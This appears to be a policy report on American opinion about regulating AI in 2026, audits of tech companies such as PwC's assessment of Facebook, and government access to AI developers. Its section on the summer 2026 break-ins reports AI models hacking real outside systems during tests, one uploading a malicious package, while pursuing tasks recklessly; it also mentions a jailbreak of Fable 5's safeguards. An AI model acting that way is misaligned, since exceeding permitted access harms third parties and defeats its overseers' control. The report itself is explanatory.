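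Support is already so high that a scandal has little room to raise it. In the Ponemon Institute's surveys, the share who wanted the government to regulate internet platforms rose from 40% to 54% after Cambridge Analytica. Support therefore rose by 14 of the 60 points it could have risen, or about 23%. The table applies the same proportion to the AI questions to give a rough estimate of how much a scandal might add.

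| What people were asked to support, autumn 2026 | Support | Support if 23% of the rest changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| More regulation of AI | 66% | 74% |
| A bipartisan agency to regulate AI | 74% | 80% |
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 89% |
| Guardrails for AI | 91% | 93% |

This is only an illustration, because Ponemon's poll probably overstated the lasting change, and the people who still oppose AI regulation may be harder to persuade than undecided Facebook users were in 2018. But even an effect that large would raise the last two rows by no more than three points, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect.

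Navigator's figures for different groups suggest an even smaller effect. Among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users. If the people who love AI came to think like the average American, their support would rise by only nine points. This is only a hint, because people can love a technology without trusting the companies behind it. Still, it suggests that many people want rules for AI without being hostile to it, as they do for cars.

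Younger people's views are another reason to doubt that distrust leads directly to support for regulation. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic survey covering all 50 states, asked Americans whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% answered "not far enough", 27% "too far", and about a third were unsure. Among adults under 30, 35% feared that it would go too far, compared with 16% of those aged 65 or over. In Gallup's next survey, trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among young adults. If distrust creates demand for regulation, their fear of overregulation should have fallen sharply since. Repeating the 2025 question would show whether it has.

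High support in a poll can also be shallow, because most of these questions mention no tradeoff. When Ipsos and Google asked whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation, Americans chose the advances by 53% to 44%. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentioned slower development as a tradeoff, and support was still 86%. People seem far more willing to slow AI down for safety than to give up medical advances to protect existing industries.

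More people want to slow AI development than stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred slowing down, while 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

After the Pentagon dispute in February gave AI users a reason to distrust OpenAI, reports that summer of AI models hacking outside systems gave people who had never used a chatbot a reason to distrust AI developers in general. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model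 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In its own review, published in September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The break-ins therefore raised doubts mainly about whether the companies could control their products, whereas the surveillance scandals had made people doubt whether companies and governments kept their word. Anthropic's disclosures may even have reassured some people about its honesty.

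The victims were also different, because Facebook's users could at least consider leaving, while a company whose systems an AI model has entered may never have been the developer's customer, so boycotts do little to protect it. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people vote for regulation because of harm to outsiders, which makes the break-ins a stronger argument for regulation than a privacy scandal that affects only a product's users.

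When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. But 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### What the before-and-after polls can show

Measuring the effect of the break-ins requires polling the same question shortly before 30 July and soon after the disclosures. Few published series come close to this.

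| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | March 2026 | September 2026: 53% | "Little changed" |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | December 2025: 60% | October 2026: 66% | +6 points |
| AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | August 2026: 11% | October 2026: 21% | +10 points |

Quinnipiac's comparison is the best evidence that the break-ins did not change Americans' overall opinion of AI, because it covers six months that include every disclosure. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but its respondents may have changed their minds before March. Gallup also let them answer that AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026. Quinnipiac's 53% would probably have been lower if it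 had offered the same option.

The Gallup, Quinnipiac and Morning Consult figures fit a decline in opinion of AI that began in late 2025 and had mostly ended by spring. Worries about work may explain part of it. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year. British opinion was also worsening before the break-ins. The share of UK adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52% between October 2023 and June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*.

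The six-point rise in support for regulation in Navigator's polls is probably real. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. But the polls were ten months apart, and the Pentagon dispute and the other causes of the decline also fell within that period. Support could have reached 66% by June.

The figures on AI as a priority are more useful because Navigator took several readings in 2026. The share rose by four points in the eight months from December to August, then by five points in each of the next two months. This acceleration fits the timing of the disclosures much better than a gradual decline in trust would. But four readings are too few for an interrupted time series analysis, and the break-ins were not the only AI news in those weeks. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an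 Associated Press report, the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in major races before the November elections. Voters may have been reacting to any of these.

A survey experiment can avoid the problem of timing. Researchers show a random half of the respondents a report of an AI break-in and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone the same questions about regulation. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups can be attributed to the report. The experiment may exaggerate people's reactions, as imagined data breaches did in Schlackl and colleagues' comparison. It may also understate them, because after months of news coverage many people in the comparison group will already have heard of the break-ins.

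### Wanting regulation and voting for it

The share of Americans who considered AI a priority had tripled by October, but only to about one in five. In Navigator's poll, 61% chose inflation and living costs, 44% the economy and jobs, and 41% healthcare, while crime and taxes each drew about as many people as AI. Most people who wanted more regulation did not choose AI, even though they could pick five issues. A politician who ignored their views on AI would therefore risk losing fewer votes than the 66% suggests.

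Whether the public stays concerned about AI matters as much as how it became concerned. In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. As they become discouraged or bored, they lose interest, and another issue takes its place. Downs thought the brief period of attention mattered because institutions created during it tend to survive.

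Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from the problem, if the arrangements causing it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention. Bulk surveillance met all three conditions, and public interest in it faded. AI clearly meets the second condition, since a billion people use ChatGPT's app each month. It may not meet the others, because nearly four in five Americans expect AI to cost jobs, and new models and incidents keep the subject in the news. Public attention to AI could last longer than attention to the NSA did, though the break-ins alone would probably not sustain it, because they directly harmed only a few organisations.

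The Associated Press poll, conducted with the research centre NORC, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought either party had an advantage in handling the issue. President Trump had argued against a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

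Public support for AI regulation is politically weaker than the polls suggest. A broad majority wants regulation, but voters who care about AI can't easily tell which party to reward. Distrust of the NSA also crossed party lines in 2013, and Congress acted on it only two years later, when a surveillance law was expiring.

### What officials did

Government agencies moved faster than legislatures usually can because they already had the powers they needed. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar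 demands.

The demand for documents on safety incidents makes a link with the break-ins plausible. But the investigation may have started before the first disclosure on 30 July, and the agency could have had other reasons to investigate.

The lawsuits from US states concern a different kind of harm. Florida sued OpenAI in June, before any of the break-ins became public, so they cannot explain that suit. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT's users. They alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

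The FTC followed the same route after Cambridge Analytica, when it fined Facebook for breaking an existing order. The agency's power over unfair or deceptive practices suits cases in which a company misleads its customers. It fits less obviously when a model breaks into the systems of an organisation that never dealt with the developer, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model before release. Investigations of past conduct can't provide the independent safety standards that 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac they wanted.

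## Whom would the public trust to audit AI developers, and what makes an audit credible?

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should test its own. But independent assessors can miss serious problems. In April 2017 the accounting firm PwC, Facebook's independent assessor, reported that the company's privacy controls were working, 16 months after Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

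In an audit, an outside body examines a company's conduct or systems against stated criteria. PwC was the kind of auditor that most people in the polls preferred. Its assessment of Facebook failed because it relied heavily on the company's own account and covered too little.

### Who should do the testing

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 86% said AI developers should have to meet independent safety standards. The question left open who would check compliance, and a company could test itself against standards that outsiders had written. In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

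*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a Verasight poll in which 89% of 1,690 adults supported having the most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. Verasight ran the poll on 18 and 19 June, six weeks before Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins, so those incidents can't explain the support. The format of the poll may have inflated that support. On publishing test results, the four possible answers add up to 100%, so the published figures include no unsure respondents.

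Other surveys had people choose between possible overseers.

| Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should test AI before release? (Gallup, 2025) | 72% | 48% | 37% (each company) |
| Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? (Navigator, October 2026) | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |
| Who should write the rules? (Gallup, 2025) | Not given | 54% | 53% (together), 16% (each its own) |

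The Gallup figures come from Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The think tank wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate support for testing. The shares favoring each tester add up to 157%, so at least one person in five must have chosen both the experts and the government. People also seem to separate writing rules from checking compliance, since the government ranked slightly ahead of an industry alliance for writing the rules but far behind experts for testing. When Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) repeated the study in June 2026 with 3,152 adults, trust in the technology was low and largely unchanged.

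Navigator's most popular option was "independent experts outside the government and artificial intelligence industry". Another option was a new federal agency resembling the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, drew 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Experts may have drawn less support than in Gallup's survey because Navigator asked about regulating AI, which includes powers that people may want elected governments to hold.

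International bodies did much better in a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People's top three choices to determine the development of expert-level and superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. The word "scientific" may have helped, since few Americans think of the United Nations as a scientific body.

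Government testing also has support. Voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favoured a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. But CBS News found that most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. Most Democrats and independents were doubtful, while Republicans were divided. An official tester would therefore face some of the distrust people feel towards whoever is in power.

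All these surveys measure trust in a label, without describing how the experts would be paid, what they could inspect or what would happen if they found a fault. Facebook's assessor shows how much those details matter.

### What PwC checked at Facebook

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of eight kinds of deceptive or unfair conduct. Restricting a post to "Friends Only" did not keep it from the apps a user's friends used, and Aleksandr Kogan's quiz later collected data the same way. Facebook also claimed to have certified the security of certain "Verified Apps" when it had not, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011).

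The FTC (2012) explained in a letter to a member of the public that it could not fine Facebook for these offences and could seek a penalty only if the company broke the resulting order. The order became final in August 2012. It required Facebook to run a privacy programme and hire a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional" to assess it within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The assessor had to certify that the programme met the order's requirements and that its controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

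Facebook chose PwC to examine its privacy programme. According to a letter Facebook (2015) sent the FTC, the company had divided the programme into nine "assertions" supported by 61 controls, which PwC tested. Accountants call this kind of work an attestation. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, points out that an attestation relies on assertions, which here came from Facebook.

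Suppose a company asserts that every app developer must accept its data policy. An assessor can confirm that every developer in a sample ticked the box and truthfully report that the control works, even though nobody has checked whether the developers then sold the data. The FTC later alleged something close to this about Facebook, which relied on developers' agreement to its terms.

MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a company under assessment chooses the professional standard its assessors apply and can change it between assessments, as Facebook did. The assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy often counts as evidence that the company follows it.

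The FTC also had trouble questioning the assessor, PwC. In June 2015, it asked how PwC had treated the companies Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", which was to forward it to the FTC. PwC said that affiliates operating independently fell outside the assessment because the order covered Facebook, Inc. It tested affiliates only where they used Facebook's own privacy controls.

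PwC's next assessment ran from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. Ten months into that period, *The Guardian* reported on Kogan's personality profiles. According to a complaint by the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2019), Kogan and Cambridge Analytica both confirmed to Facebook within days that he had given the firm the profiles. More than 30 Facebook employees learned of the transfer, including senior managers in the legal and privacy groups. In June 2016 Kogan admitted that he had also passed on the underlying user data.

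PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", the Daily Herald reported, citing copies of PwC's report that the campaign group EPIC had obtained through open-records requests. The 54-page document was so heavily redacted that readers could not tell exactly what PwC had studied.

The public still does not know whether Facebook told PwC about Kogan. If it did not, PwC was depending on its client to mention the most important privacy failure of the period, and if it did, PwC gave that failure too little weight to change its conclusion. According to Gizmodo, Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that Facebook should, in retrospect, have notified the FTC but had no legal duty to do so.

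PwC's next report, covering 2017 to 2019, did fault Facebook for mismanaging its required privacy training and not properly vetting new products, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* (2019). The firm and the order were the same as before, but Cambridge Analytica was now front-page news and the FTC was investigating. Assessors plausibly look harder when they expect someone to check their work, although Facebook's controls may also have got worse.

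### The 2019 order

Facebook's $5 billion penalty was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement because they considered it too lenient. The settlement's rules for the assessor may matter more than the penalty.

Under the new order, the assessor must do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove it. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. When the data of 500 or more users is compromised, Facebook must document the incident and send the record to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering it. Under a similar rule in 2015, PwC would probably have received a record of Kogan's transfer by January 2016. The order also covers WhatsApp and Instagram, which closes much of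 the gap in coverage of affiliates.

Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) reports that the FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, told a senator in October 2019 that the agency had "effectively removed" insufficiently rigorous assessors by declining to approve them again. The consultancy Protiviti took over the assessments of Facebook. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, Protiviti did not rely on management's assertions, and it concluded that Facebook had laid the foundations for improvement but had moved too slowly in several areas. This was more useful than PwC's 2017 report, though redactions again hid the details.

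Acting on such a report can take years. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had broken the new order, citing the gaps the assessor had found. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that its programme was working well and that it would have spent more than $5 billion on it by the end of that year. In April 2026 Meta was still asking a court to stop the proceedings, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

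### The court and the board that watched the NSA

The NSA's overseers also depended on the agency they were supposed to check. In August 2013 Reggie Walton, then chief judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the *Washington Post* that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and could not investigate violations itself.

In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11%, had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA had done this without the judges' knowledge since the court first approved the programme in 2006. The court could impose a penalty once it had the facts. Judge Walton made the agency seek approval for individual searches for several months. In 2011 another judge, John Bates, complained that the government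 had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme for the third time in less than three years.

PCLOB, the oversight board, had better access. Its members could read classified files and question officials, and they heard in public from critics of the phone records programme. In 2014 the board rejected the legal basis that the judges had accepted for the programme and published its reasoning at length. Congress later let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in significant cases.

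But the board could only make recommendations, and it was easy to disable. It had judged one president's surveillance programme independently, but it lost that independence under another when the Trump administration dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. That left one member, too few for the board to take formal decisions. Walton, by then hearing the case as an ordinary trial judge, ruled in May that two of the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court blocked his ruling.

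### What AI developers have to show outsiders

These cases suggest that a credible audit needs an auditor the audited body can't steer, direct access to the evidence, a scope that covers the likely failures, published findings, and consequences when the findings are bad. PwC's 2017 assessment was weak on all five. The surveillance court could impose consequences but lacked direct access to the evidence, while PCLOB had access and published its findings but had no power to enforce them. The rules for AI developers in late 2026 have similar gaps.

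| Rules | Outside testing | Reporting | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, since January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far they used it | Public safety framework and model reports; critical incidents to the state within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
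| New York, from January 2027 | Not required | Public safety framework; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House agreement, September 2026 | Promised voluntarily | No new federal duty | None specified |

The EU's oversight of AI developers comes closest to the 2019 Facebook order. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. The code calls for independent evaluators unless a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found.

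California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The state's current law places its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the 9% that Facebook paid.

President Trump announced an agreement with technology executives after a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. Instead of new federal rules, the executives accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls, according to Claims Journal. The announcement followed several security breaches, including a July attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Refusing an assessment would not in itself break any law, but the FTC can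 pursue a company that publicly promises one and then misrepresents it, much as it pursued Facebook over "Verified Apps". A voluntary pledge could therefore gain some legal force once a company advertises it.

Outside evaluators see only part of what developers do. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which many outside testers cannot do. But METR also relied on OpenAI's answers about how it had trained the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. This resembles the arrangement in which PwC wrote to the FTC through its client, although it does not prove that anyone softened the text.

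The most serious gap in audits may be their scope. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while companies were testing their own models, so an evaluator who received only a finished model might never have heard of them. California defines a critical incident largely by death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, so the definition may not cover a model that entered another company's systems without hurting anyone. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers' own disclosures, just as the surveillance court learned of the NSA's violations from the government's own disclosures.

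### Secrecy, cost and false reassurance

AI developers have real secrets to protect, and a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help criminals exploit them. Meta defended the redactions in its own assessments on similar grounds. In MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, the company says that the FTC chose the redactions with input from Meta and the assessor, and that the law protects confidential commercial information. But an auditor can give the regulator the full report and still publish what it examined, what it could not examine and what it concluded, without revealing how to build a model. The redactions to PwC's 2017 report obscured even what PwC had examined.

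Thorough audits are expensive. William Kovacic, a former Republican member of the FTC, described the Facebook assessments as an attempt to do oversight "on the cheap". Meta has spent billions on its privacy programme, although audits were only part of it. Cost is a good reason to exempt small developers, as California's revenue threshold largely does, but it is a weaker objection to auditing companies that can afford to train the most powerful models.

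Another worry is that auditors could gain too much power. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until its assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. A legal commentary, *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors' data* (2023), objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". This is a serious objection, because no voter or court chose the assessor, and a cautious assessor might refuse to sign anything. Regulators could instead make the decision themselves, using the audit as evidence and allowing the company to appeal. The 80% who told Verasight that the government should be able to block a risky system were endorsing something closer to this arrangement.

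Some officials fear that any delay would help China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. Gallup posed a similar choice in 2025, and 80% preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The question did not name China, but 79% of the same respondents thought it important for the United States to have the more advanced technology.

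The best-supported objection to audits is that they can reassure people without checking much. PwC gave the FTC a clean report on Facebook while Facebook knew of a serious failure. According to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*, Gray wanted the agency to reject vague reports on topics the company had selected. An AI regulator could go further and repeat some of the auditors' tests itself, without telling them which. Auditors would then have more reason to be thorough before a scandal than PwC apparently did.

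## Would the public accept security agencies having access to AI developers?

In polls from 2026, most Americans wanted the government to test powerful AI models before release, but most opposed letting it force AI companies to allow unrestricted use of their technology. Opinion on access to users' conversations depended on whether the question mentioned a crime. After a mass shooting by a former ChatGPT user, 77% of Canadians wanted the law to require AI companies to report illegal activity to the authorities. But 60% of Americans thought it unacceptable for the government to monitor citizens' online activity in general.

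A security agency is an intelligence, defence or law enforcement body, such as the NSA, the Pentagon or the FBI. It might want to test a developer's model before release, use the model in its own work, or read what people type into it. Polls often don't distinguish between these kinds of access, though someone could welcome testing and still object to the FBI reading chats.

### Testing a model before release

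The main US tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

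Security agencies already help test AI models. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI runs tests in classified environments. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what an attacker could do with them. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The NSA was a founding member of the taskforce in November 2024.

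On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes a voluntary 30-day review for models that reach certain benchmarks, which will be classified and may never be published. The America First Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that supports government access, says the order aims to let agencies strengthen networks and infrastructure before attackers can use the same models. Agencies that do this would be using the models as well as testing them.

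Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, also tests models before release. The institute and the US government both tried to break the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June.

### Using a model for defence or intelligence

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that until February 2026, Anthropic was the only one of its peers approved for classified military systems. OpenAI took its place after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Google also signed a deal with the Pentagon.

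The contracts set most of the specific limits on use, such as OpenAI's clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, objects to such limits, arguing that a company's terms of service should not override the lawful missions of the armed forces. It also repeats the Pentagon's point that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, which does not address Amodei's worry about legal surveillance.

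Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, conclude that democratic institutions need repair, since no company is reliably more ethical than its rivals. This matters in practice because OpenAI's contract gained protections over a weekend, and a later change could remove them just as easily.

### Obtaining users' conversations

US investigators generally need a search warrant to obtain the content of stored messages, but a subpoena can be enough to get details such as the account holder's name. In October 2025 Forbes reported on the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse investigation.

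Foreigners abroad have less protection. Section 702, the law behind PRISM, lets the government collect their messages without individual warrants, and its definition of a service provider probably covers chatbot companies. The ChatGPT app has a billion monthly users, and at least 660 million of them must live outside the United States, which has about 340 million inhabitants.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests. Forbes reported that OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and gave governments information from 132 accounts. Those numbers are very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they are two years old. Companies can also report national security orders only in broad ranges, so the published counts are a poor measure of intelligence requests.

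Counts of government requests also do not include what a company reports on its own initiative. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user whose chats described gun violence. Its staff decided the chats did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police, according to the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killing eight people, six of them children.

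OpenAI then promised to loosen its rules on referring users to the police and to set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. It is unclear whether an earlier report would have prevented the attack. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police already knew the attacker well. They had gone to the home on several mental health calls and had once seized firearms there, which the lawful owner successfully petitioned to get back.

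### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the models down for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

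In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The America First Policy Institute defends the order as a way to keep the models from adversaries such as China. According to some reports, officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim comes from anonymous sources.

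Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that no developer could make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

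On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to The Next Web, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity. The company also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

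*Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump’s Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) reports that some of the company's employees believed the government was deliberately trying to harm its business. The suspicion is understandable, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, and in August a court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. But a real jailbreak preceded the June order, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days on terms mostly about security. The evidence for retaliation is therefore much weaker here than in the Pentagon dispute.

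### What people told pollsters

| Question (2026) | For access | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI for national security risks before release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, May) | 76% | 12% | Not asked | 76% |
| Compel AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations (Data for Progress, March) | 39% | 53% | 27% | 55% |
| Use emergency laws to make AI companies comply (Morning Consult, February) | 35% | 45% | 28% | 54% |
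| Compel unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data (Data for Progress, March) | 29% | 66% | 23% | 40% |
| Monitor US citizens' online activity (YouGov, June) | 24% | 60% | 12% | 40% |

Testing is the most popular kind of access by a wide margin, but the first row comes from a poll of 750 Republican voters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) described testing as a plan President Trump was considering, which probably raised their support. The group campaigns for AI rules. In the same poll, 81% thought the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts found a serious cyber or biological threat.

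The best figure for voters of all parties comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group. The institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support was lowest for national security testing, at 59%, and highest for mandatory safety standards over no regulation, at 78%. Mentioning national security therefore doesn't seem to make oversight more popular overall, though Republicans were more supportive than Democrats on the security questions. Polling ended on 11 June, the day before the government restricted Anthropic's models, so the results don't reflect any effect of that episode on opinion.

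These poll questions mention the federal government. A respondent who pictures a civilian laboratory might support testing but object to the NSA doing it, so the polls probably overstate support for testing by a security agency.

Opinion on the Pentagon dispute followed party lines. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47% of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defence Secretary Hegseth. Among Democrats the split was 78% to 4%, and among Republicans it was 14% to 62%. On a more general question in the same survey, which also offered compromise as an option, 42% said a company should decide how the military uses its technology, 17% said the military should be able to use it regardless, and 23% chose compromise.

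Many of these opinions were new. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation commissioned, found that 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute on 25 February, two days before Trump barred Anthropic from federal work. Even so, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

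Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters about military operations and the analysis of citizens' data, and found ten points more support for the military version. Both questions used the words "compel" and "unrestricted", which are likely to put people off. A question about lawful access under a contract might have found more support. The question on personal data was about using AI to analyse location, browsing and phone records, so it is weak evidence of how people would view access to their chats.

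The closest evidence on chatbot conversations is YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), which surveyed 1,003 US citizens from 15 to 18 June about 13 other kinds of information. For emails, 59% thought government monitoring was acceptable only when the person was under investigation for a crime, 26% said it was never acceptable and 6% said it always was. For medical records, 45% said it was never acceptable. People write to chatbots about their health, among other things, so opinion on access to these conversations may fall between opinion on emails and on medical records.

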